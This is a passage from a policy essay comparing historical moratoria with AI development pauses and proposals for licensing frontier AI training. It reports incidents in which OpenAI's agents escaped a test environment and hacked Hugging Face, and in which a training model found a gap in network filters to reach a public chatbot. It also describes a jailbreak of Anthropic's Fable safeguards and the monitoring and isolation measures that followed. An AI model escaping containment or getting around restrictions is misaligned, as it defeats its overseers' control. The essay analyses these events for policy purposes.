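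NOAA has certified one of the company's exploration applications, meaning it considers the company capable and its plans sufficient. Conservation groups sued over the certification in September, arguing that NOAA had kept the relevant documents from the public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

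The company expects a decision on its combined application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). That decision covers only certification. If NOAA certifies the application, it will then prepare an environmental impact statement and take more public comments, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). The company expects the whole process to be complete by the end of March 2027. As of early December 2026, commercial mining of the deep seabed has not begun anywhere.

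The authority and the European Commission dispute the legal basis for American permits. NOAA maintains that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. A company with an American permit could still have trouble selling its metal or hiring ships in countries that regard the mining as illegal.

### Votes, defaults and exits

| | Whaling | Antarctic minerals | Deep seabed |
|---|---|---|---|
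| Agreement needed to allow the activity | Three quarters of votes cast | All consultative parties, or the review procedure from 2048 | Consensus of 36 council members on the rules |
| Result if nobody agrees | Catch limits stay at zero | Ban continues | Disputed since July 2023 |
| Ways out | Objection, reservation, research permits, withdrawal on six months' notice | Withdrawal if an agreed change stalls | Permits from a country outside the treaty |
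| Who has used them | Norway, Iceland, Japan | Nobody | Companies applying to the United States |

The EU had a demanding voting rule for GM crops too, but the European Commission could decide when ministers were deadlocked, and it ended the pause on imports that way. Neither the whaling nor the Antarctic agreement has a body with that power. The seabed clause was also meant to get past a deadlock, by letting an application go ahead without finished rules, but governments could not agree on what the clause required.

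The whaling pause seems to have prevented less hunting and lasted longer because countries could easily escape it. Norway and Iceland can hunt while remaining members, so they lose little when talks fail. Japan gave up its vote when it left, though several countries that share its views remain members. In the bargaining model described earlier, a pause lasts longer when the people it hurts most can escape it. If the pause had been harder to escape, the three countries might have pushed more for a deal, but they might equally have left in the 1980s and kept hunting on a larger scale.

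A treaty also cannot bind a country that never joined, and the proposed AI treaties would have the same problem. The United States voted against the 1969 resolution and stayed out of the convention, so strictly speaking it is not defecting from the seabed pause. The company is closer to a defector, because its subsidiaries accepted the authority's contracts and Nauru triggered the deadline for mining rules on behalf of one of them.

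### Whether a clock produces rules

The 1990 review date for whaling may have prompted scientists to write a formula, and the commission accepted a draft only two years late. But governments had promised a review without promising a decision, and the limits would stay at zero whatever the review found. Countries that wanted to whale had nothing to gain by waiting for another review, and Norway resumed whaling in 1993.

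Nauru's deadline also sped up the drafting. The council met three times in each of the next two years, and by 2024 it was working from a single text of all the draft rules. The deadline may also have hardened opposition, because countries that had paid little attention to the seabed now feared mining was about to begin. Less than two years after the deadline passed, The Metals Company switched to the American route, complaining of the authority's delays.

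The company could apply in Washington only because Congress had passed a law in 1980 and a president wanted American supplies of metals that China dominates, so the two-year deadline alone does not explain its defection. It might have gone there even if no country had ever used the two-year clause. Carvalho hoped that finished rules would make the American route less attractive, which suggests that the lack of rules mattered more than the missed deadline.

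The pause on Antarctic mining had no deadline, yet it is the only one of the three pauses during which governments completed a full licensing system. They took eleven years to complete it, and then Australia and France refused to ratify the treaty. No company was ready to mine yet, so nobody was losing money during the talks, but there was also no industry to defend the treaty when the two governments turned against it.

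## Pauses already tried on AI

Each AI pause that has taken effect came from one company, agency or legislature and covered a single product, company or use. No government has stopped AI development in general, and no treaty limits AI the way the whaling convention limits whaling. The table leaves out local freezes on data centres because they restrict buildings.

| Pause | Start | Exit condition | End | Duration | Ending |
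|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's facial recognition, police use | June 2020 | One year, later none | None announced | 6½ years so far | Still frozen |
| Facial recognition, New York schools | December 2020 | Study and official decision | September 2023 | 2 years 9 months | Prohibition |
| Facial recognition, Virginia local police | July 2021 | New statute | July 2022 | 1 year | Workable regime, provisionally |
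| ChatGPT in Italy | March 2023 | Privacy fixes | April 2023 | 4 weeks | Resumed after fixes |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | None announced | 30 June 2026 | 18 days | Lapse, with informal approvals |
| OpenAI, some training | Summer 2026 | Stronger safeguards | August 2026 | 2 weeks | Resumed under its own rules |
| OpenAI, most capable models | 20 September 2026 | Gap closed and more testing | 1 October 2026 | 11 days | Resumed under its own rules |
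| Chatbots in toys, California | September 2026 | Fixed date | None | Under 3 months so far | Still frozen |

Italy and OpenAI were not waiting for anyone to write new public rules, so none of the five endings used so far fits them.

### Facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a face in a photo or video with a database of known faces. In 2019, federal tests found that many systems wrongly matched Black and Asian faces more often than white ones. On 10 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon began a one-year ban on police use of its software, Rekognition. It hoped the ban would give Congress enough time to pass rules.

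Congress passed no rules on facial recognition, and in May 2021 Amazon extended its pause on police use of its software until further notice. Amazon had made the pause depend on Congress, which lost nothing by not acting. The police did not lose much either, because other companies kept selling them similar software.

From July 2021, Virginia barred local and campus police from buying or using facial recognition unless the legislature expressly allowed it in a new statute. The legislature passed one at its next regular session. Since July 2022, police have been able to use the technology for a list of purposes, if the software is at least 98% accurate for every demographic group in federal tests. A match alone does not justify an arrest. The federal government was already running those tests, so Virginia did not have to create a standard or an agency to apply it. This case's code is provisional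 because the law sets conditions for using the software but does not require each police department to get approval.

New York's pause began after a school district in Lockport switched on a facial recognition system in 2020. That December, the state barred schools from using technology that identifies people by their bodies until officials had studied it and the education commissioner had authorised it. The study, published in August 2023, concluded that the risks of facial recognition in schools might outweigh the benefits. The next month, the commissioner banned facial recognition in schools but let districts decide about other methods, such as fingerprints. As with fracking, New York had asked whether the activity was safe enough to allow, and hardly anyone in the state depended on it yet.

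### Italy and ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and that nothing kept young children from using it. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy.

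On 11 April the authority required OpenAI to explain how it used people's data, let them object to its use in training, let them have false information corrected or deleted, and ask users their age. OpenAI restored access on 28 April. It had until the end of September to set up a proper age check, so the halt ended before the company had met one of the main demands. The authority kept investigating and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI appealed the fine.

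The Italian authority could act this fast because the EU's general privacy law already applied and no new rules were needed. Some users evaded the block even though it lasted only four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italians made more use of tools for getting around it.

### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*,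 2026).

The two sides gave very different accounts of the reason. Amazon researchers had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described this as enabling a cyber weapon. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he said Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too.

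Anthropic's tests are the more specific evidence, but Anthropic has the most to gain. Suspicion of the government's motives was also reasonable, because the Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement applies at once, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never on this scale.

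It is doubtful that the law allows this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter covered all foreigners, yet cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China. The letter also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies. The harder problem is that Fable's users receive only its answers, never the model itself, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis more plausible, because some answers might themselves count as controlled technology. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which it thought necessary because the controls had not traditionally covered such access. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the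 controls a week later, so the case may never settle whether they were lawful.

The department restored access in two steps. On 26 June it let a list of organisations use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but left the restrictions on Fable unchanged (Fortune, 2026). That order makes sense if the department was worried about who had access. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if the company fails to meet these commitments or circumstances change (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

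Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but stops harmless requests more often. This was an improvement, though a small one if the company is right that the technique exposed nothing dangerous.

### Licensing without a statute

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release. The order stated that nothing in the section creating the scheme authorised mandatory licensing. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls made the scheme voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to selected partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. It reportedly finished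 the details of the scheme in early August but did not publish them.

The think tank opposes the administration politically but concedes that another president might legitimately have acted against Mythos in the same way. It objects to the secrecy, which could let a president approve one company's model and hold back a rival's without giving reasons.

The GPT-5.6 case can fairly be called "licensing", since OpenAI waited for permission before going ahead, though it had no clear legal duty to wait. It is the opposite of a regime on paper, because approvals are given under rules that nobody outside the government and the companies can read. The pause on Fable and Mythos fits "lapse" best. The Commerce Department had cited a power to impose interim controls, and it withdrew those controls without replacing them with permanent ones.

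Rozenshtein, the Center for American Progress and Anthropic all want Congress to set out a proper process in law. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but it warned that if a narrow flaw were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one. No safeguards are perfect yet, so a licensing law would have to specify how much failure is acceptable.

### OpenAI stops its own training

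The June order kept two finished models from users. OpenAI's pauses dealt with accidents before release, which controls on public access would not have prevented. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then found early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability defined as "critical" in OpenAI's safety policy.

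OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research computers better and monitor more of its training. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, and many uses of Astra had to wait until they met the new security standard. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers.

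These precautions did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a model in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web for information about a person. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it tried other routes, found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause was to last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI also decided not to resume training that model.

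During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that a company should document why a major training run is safe before continuing it. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that AI safety cases can yet be as rigorous as the ones in those industries.

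OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without live internet access. It also had teams of its own AI agents attack its defences. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI said none of these weaknesses offered an easy way out that its monitors would miss, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). By November, the company was isolating models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely during internal use, and guarding against misuse and misalignment after release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

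Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* noted that OpenAI will restore access when better safeguards justify it, but has not explained what those safeguards would be. So when the 11-day pause ended, a narrower one remained, with only a vague condition for ending it. OpenAI wrote the rules, decided when it had met them and supplied most of the public evidence that it had.

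### Chatbots in toys

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's pause on chatbots in toys into law on 10 September 2026 (The Straits Times, *California enacts new curbs on social media for children*). For four years, nobody may make or sell a toy for children under 16 that contains a companion chatbot, meaning one that can keep up a relationship with the user. The bill's author argued that such toys lacked proper safeguards and that researchers had found some discussing sex in detail (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*). The American Academy of Pediatrics in California supported the bill, and the Civil Justice Association of California opposed it (California State Assembly).

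A manufacturer cannot get a toy approved by testing it or adding parental controls, according to The National Law Review's *California AI Toy Bill Brings Software Behavior Into Product Safety*. It has to change the toy so that the bill's definition no longer covers it. This makes the pause easy to enforce, but it leaves California with no experience of licensed toys when the four years end.

If legislators do nothing more, the toys will be legal again, though probably regulated. On the same day, Newsom signed a separate law that requires parental controls and risk assessments for chatbots. Toy companies can therefore expect tolerable rules if they wait, and the bargaining models predict that they will resist stricter ones.

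### What carries over to a general halt

The four halts that ended within a month could each be lifted once one company fixed a problem, such as a privacy notice or a network filter. Ending the facial recognition pauses required a statute or an official study, and none ended in less than a year. Ending a halt to training until licensing rules exist would also depend on government action, so the short pauses are a poor guide to how long it would last.

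Customers also had alternatives when Fable became unavailable, since they could still use Anthropic's older models or a competitor's. Nobody knows how much pressure there would be to end a halt on every company's new models at once. Existing models would presumably stay available, which would make such a halt milder than it sounds.

Another difference is that a company pausing alone loses ground to competitors every week, which gives it a strong reason to restart quickly. During OpenAI's August pause, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A general halt would remove this reason to restart as long as everyone complied, but someone would have to check that they did. OpenAI's pauses did not test that kind of checking, since the company was monitoring only itself.

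These pauses show that a leading developer can stop training its most capable models, change how it trains them and start again in less than two weeks. It is much less certain that a developer could keep its staff and investors through a halt of several years, which is how long American agencies usually take to write a rule.

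## Proposals to pause frontier AI training until licensing rules exist

OpenAI stopped and restarted its own training within 11 days in the autumn of 2026. Several campaigns and bills call for governments to make every developer stop at the same time, and to let training resume only when safety rules exist or someone has shown that more capable models can be controlled. No legislature has passed such a pause. The most detailed proposal before a legislature is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September 2026.

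### A pause and a ban in the same bill

The pause would cover AI systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). Any company building or selling such systems would then need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

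Ten thousand AI chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in early 2023, took roughly that many operations, so the pause would stop work on almost every new model from a leading developer.

During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Models already on the market could apparently stay there, so developers would keep their existing income, as incumbents do in most pauses. But a ban on modification could stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a safety fault, unless the law or the department made an exception.

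The bill's other main provision is a permanent ban on superintelligence, which Sanders and Casar defined more narrowly as September went on. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill they introduced three weeks later covered systems that exceed human performance across most domains, or that are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

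The ban would also cover systems well short of superintelligence. It would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits (Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*, 2026). These include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction, or modify the system's own functions.

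This may matter more to the leading developers than the pause does. The sponsors' own press release states that current models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Reason, a libertarian magazine, concludes that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. The sponsors could answer that a company might remove the dangerous capabilities under the department's supervision and then apply for a charter. Removing knowledge about weapons seems feasible, but removing the ability to do AI research would be much harder because it relies on the same programming and experimental skills that customers pay for.

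The pause could therefore end in two ways under the bill. Large systems without the listed traits could come under a licensing regime, while the most capable ones would be banned regardless of what rules the department wrote. Individuals who recklessly broke the main provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

### How each proposal would end

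The call for a pause goes back to an open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 1,000 business leaders and researchers asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories continued. The signatories had also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause.

Later proposals set stricter conditions. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants a treaty under which an international agency would approve large training runs and allow systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety "can be guaranteed". *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would use national licensing and international agreements to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In October 2025, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among many others, called for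 a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The next month, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would cap the size of training runs, restrict dangerous research, and check compliance by tracking AI chips.

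Sanders introduced an earlier Senate bill in March 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would pause data center construction rather than AI training.

| Proposal | Exit condition | Who controls it | Expiry date | If nobody agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | At least six months pass | AI laboratories, or governments if they step in | None, only a minimum | Training resumes |
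| PauseAI | Guaranteed safety and democratic control | International agency | None | Pause continues, perhaps forever |
| ControlAI | Institutions and science able to control advanced AI | Governments | Aims for 20 years | Superintelligence stays barred |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody in particular | None | Prohibition continues |
| MIRI researchers' draft | AI development no longer poses catastrophic risks | Member governments | None | Limits continue |
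| Data centre bill | New laws that meet a list of conditions and expressly end the freeze | Congress and the president | None | Construction stays frozen |
| Superintelligence bill, pause | Fully staffed department with rules | President, Congress and department | None in the sponsors' summary | Pause continues |
| Superintelligence bill, ban | None | Congress, by repeal | None | Ban continues |

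Only the 2023 letter would let training resume if people failed to agree. Its signers had little choice, because they were asking companies to pause voluntarily. The later proposals were written after nobody had stopped, and they put the burden on whoever wants to continue.

It is also easier to tell whether a department has rules than whether there is "broad scientific consensus," which no official body determines. India's environment minister set a similar condition for Bt brinjal, which had to satisfy both the public and professionals. PauseAI accepts that the problem of controlling such systems may be unsolvable, and says that in that case nobody should ever train them.

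The superintelligence bill's pause has the easiest exit condition to meet of all the open-ended proposals, because it requires an institution and a set of rules but not proof that AI is safe.

### Conditions in the data centre bill

From the day the data centre bill became law, nobody could build a new AI data centre or upgrade an existing one. The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack.

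To end the freeze, Congress would have to pass laws ensuring all of the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release.
- Workers share in the economic gains, and policies are in place to prevent AI from displacing them.
- New data centres do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment.
- Affected communities can reject a data centre.
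- Data centres receive no subsidies and create union jobs.

Only the first item concerns licensing AI. A company that accepted every safety rule would still have to wait for Congress to settle how to share the wealth from automation, which is a much bigger dispute than licensing. The Philippine mining freeze was meant to last until only one law passed, on dividing mining revenue, and it still ended before that happened.

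The laws would also have to end the freeze expressly. Without this clause, a developer could argue in court that Congress had done enough to end it. But one Congress cannot bind the next, so a later one could repeal the whole Act without meeting any of the conditions. The list therefore has little legal force and shows what the sponsor would demand in return for ending the freeze. The need for a new statute, whichever route Congress takes, is the main obstacle.

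The bill would let training continue in existing data centres but limit how far developers could expand. Because it would freeze upgrades, it is harsher on incumbents than most pauses, and according to the bargaining models they would push harder to end it. They would probably favour repeal, since a repeal is far easier to draft than laws that meet the listed requirements.

### Why stop before writing the rules

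Supporters first cite the incidents of 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes how OpenAI agents coordinated in July to break the company's restrictions and how OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. The announcement adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to stop or pause development if their models became too capable for their safeguards.

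OpenAI paused in August, so the sponsors go too far in claiming that none of these companies has taken meaningful steps to back up its promise. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart. Casar argued that leaving safety to each firm's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", Roll Call reported.

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks the current path will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Their support carries some weight because they know the technology and would lose work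 if the bill passed, though they are few and self-selected.

The models of waiting and bargaining supply two further arguments for a pause. A regulator may learn from its mistakes too late if the harm is irreversible, as it could be if a model escaped permanently. And developers who can't release anything new until the rules exist have a reason to help finish them.

A pause would also keep frontier models from advancing while officials write the rules. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Without a pause, a federal rule that takes four years to write could easily describe models that nobody uses any more.

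It is less clear how much anyone would learn during the pause. Researchers could still test released models and study how they work, but they could not fine-tune a covered model, which many safety experiments require. For example, a researcher might train a model to misbehave and then check whether a monitoring method detects it. Researchers also could not observe problems that appear only in more capable models. A pause this broad would prevent some of the learning meant to justify it, but an exemption for supervised safety research would fix much of the problem.

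### If nobody staffs the regulator

The bill makes the end of the pause depend on a department that does not exist. The president would have to nominate its leaders, the Senate would have to confirm them, and Congress would have to fund the staff. Any of the three could prolong the pause by doing nothing, as happened with publicly funded IVF research when its ethics board lapsed.

A new agency can go years without a confirmed director. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013, because Republican senators wanted to change the law first. The bureau could do part of its work in the meantime. If AI training could not resume until a new department was "fully staffed", partial operation might not be enough to end the pause, and someone would have to decide whether a department with a few vacancies met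 that condition.

Under an open-ended pause, the officials with a reason to leave the regulator's posts empty would be those who opposed advanced AI altogether. They might be a president, or a majority in one chamber that refused to confirm nominees or pay for staff. In the bargaining example, they are the party whose ideal is zero, which never needs to accept an offer. People usually raise this objection with a different official in mind, a president hostile to regulation who withholds staff and money from the regulator. But a president who wanted American companies to build superintelligence, as Donald Trump does, would have good reason to fill the posts quickly, probably with people who would write lenient rules.

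Officials would need time to write licensing rules even if they acted in good faith. GAO found that rules took just over four years on average at agencies that already had offices and staff. For a new department, two years would therefore be quick, and five would not be unusual.

An expiry date would limit the delay, but opponents of regulation would then only have to wait for the pause to end. The bill could instead name an existing agency to decide applications under interim rules if the department was not ready by a certain date. Neither side could then get what it wanted by stalling. This would also make the pause much more like ordinary licensing introduced hastily.

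### Rivals abroad

An American law would bind only companies within reach of American courts. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and he again opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

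Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did, according to quotations in Sanders's data centre bill. Such statements are easy to make while no agreement on a joint pause exists, but they suggest that foreign competition is the main objection for at least two of the leading developers.

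PauseAI wants individual countries, above all the United States, to act immediately, but it does not expect countries or companies to hold back for long while others continue. If foreign developers are a year behind when a country pauses, they could catch up in about a year. If the pause lasted four years until a rule was issued, they would have the remaining three to move ahead.

Both of Sanders's bills partly address AI development abroad. The September bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls. The data centre bill would bar exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country could meet all the conditions, so the ban would cut off America's allies as well as its rivals. It could slow foreign developers for some years, but it would cost American chip companies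 a great deal and give other governments a strong reason to build their own chips.

MIRI's researchers put the international agreement first for this reason, and much of their draft deals with verification. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Waiting for one could postpone any pause indefinitely, and a national pause might be the only thing that persuades another government to negotiate. Past pauses offer little help in choosing between these views. The whaling and seabed pauses show that countries will use an exit if one exists, but no single country held most of either industry at the start.

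### A number that goes out of date

A compute threshold lets a developer tell before training whether the rule applies, but it becomes less effective as developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years, a model that now takes 10^25 operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10^23, and 100 of the chips assumed earlier could train it in five weeks. The training run would be far below the threshold, and an inspector looking for large data centres would probably miss it.

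The bill deals with this by having the department's secretary adjust the threshold every year, according to The Standard. But there is no secretary until the Senate confirms one. If staffing is slow, the threshold stays at 10^25 during the years when the pause has to hold. Congress could avoid this by having an existing agency adjust the threshold.

PauseAI also counts a system as covered if it has more than a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, or if its developers expect it to outperform GPT-4. The ability criterion covers capable models trained so efficiently that they fall below the compute threshold. But it also brings back the uncertainty that the threshold was supposed to remove, since nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it. The group expects that a dangerous model will eventually cost only a few thousand dollars to train. It suggests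 that governments might then have to restrict the publication of new training methods and even limit improvements in chips. A pause that began with a few large companies could therefore spread to much of computer science, which is a serious argument against letting it run for decades.

### People who want a pause but not the ban

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, was open to a pause but did not support the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published the day the sponsors announced the bill, Marcus (2026) accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps even for several years. He also said the country certainly needs an AI agency, as he had told the Senate in 2023.

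He objects to the permanent ban because he thinks it is too broad and would guarantee that the United States falls behind. He also thinks the sponsors underestimate how hard it is to measure whether AI exceeds human ability, and that authoritarians could exploit the vagueness. He was responding to the first version, which set the lower bar of matching human performance. The later wording partly addresses his complaint about breadth but doesn't make measurement easier.

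Marcus prefers language from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 letter. Under Aguirre's wording, developers could build more capable and autonomous systems only after showing a competent independent authority that they can control those systems. Less advanced tools could continue in the meantime. Marcus likes this wording because it gives companies a standard to meet, whereas only Congress could undo a permanent ban.

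New Jersey's repeal of its nuclear limit supports him on this point, because it replaced the limit with a condition that a company could satisfy. But Aguirre's wording also has a gap, because it depends on a competent independent authority, the same institution that the bill would pause AI to create.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, rejects the premise of these proposals. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023), its Center for Data Innovation argued that fears about AI follow a familiar cycle, in which alarm over a new technology grows and then fades as people get used to it, and that policymakers who act at the height of the alarm may block useful products. This warning is fair for many past technologies, possibly including GM food, but it fits AI less well now than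 in 2023, because developers have since reported that their own agents broke into other companies' systems.

### Oversight without stopping first

The leading alternative in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026. It would let training continue while the Commerce Department wrote the rules. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the Sanders-Casar threshold, and its main duties would fall on companies that also spend heavily on AI.

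The Act would license auditors instead of AI models. These auditors, called independent verification organisations, would assess whether the largest developers were keeping catastrophic risks acceptably low. The assessments would apply only to "very large" developers, defined as companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. An auditor could lose its licence if it approved models that turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

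The Act defines "acceptable" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophe is, roughly, a single incident of certain kinds that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. PauseAI demands guaranteed safety, which allows no such trade-off. The Act's balancing test is easier to meet, but two honest auditors could disagree about whether a model with large benefits and a small chance of disaster passes it.

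Officials would have 180 days to write most of the rules. That is optimistic, since agencies took longer than that on all 16 rules that GAO timed. If officials missed the deadline, developers could keep training, and the public would bear the risk of the delay. Under a pause like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill, the delay would burden developers instead.

The FRONTIER Act requires officials to review its thresholds at least every two years, taking account of more efficient training methods, but the provision on updates allows them only to raise the thresholds. If dangerous models became possible below 10^26 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

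A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to BillTrack50. Expiry would end the oversight and leave the activity unrestricted, the reverse of its effect in most pauses pending rules.

The Trump administration has moved the least toward licensing. Executive Order 14409, the June order that set up the voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government, rules out mandatory licensing before release. Congress could still create a licensing system, but the order shows how the current president would probably approach appointments to a department created to license AI.

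On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. This would create a series of possible pauses, each with an exit condition that a developer could meet. The suggested measure is perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The proposal also does not specify who would judge the safeguards, which determines whether it amounts to licensing or to another promise by the companies.

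### What the public supports

PauseAI reports that 64–69% of Americans support a pause, but does not quote the questions they were asked. The wording matters because someone who would accept a six-month pause may not want one that lasts until Congress has created and staffed a department, and few people have a settled view of what "advanced AI" covers.

In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published with the October 2025 statement, 64% of American adults thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The poll is good evidence that most Americans dislike the idea of rushing ahead. It cannot show a majority for either half of the Sanders-Casar bill, because the 64% includes both people who would lift a pause after testing and people who want a permanent ban.

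Most of the local measures to restrict data centres passed in November 2026, but voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on the grid, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. These votes don't show whether people support a pause on training, because someone can oppose a nearby data centre and still be happy for a company to train its next model somewhere else.

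### The next Congress

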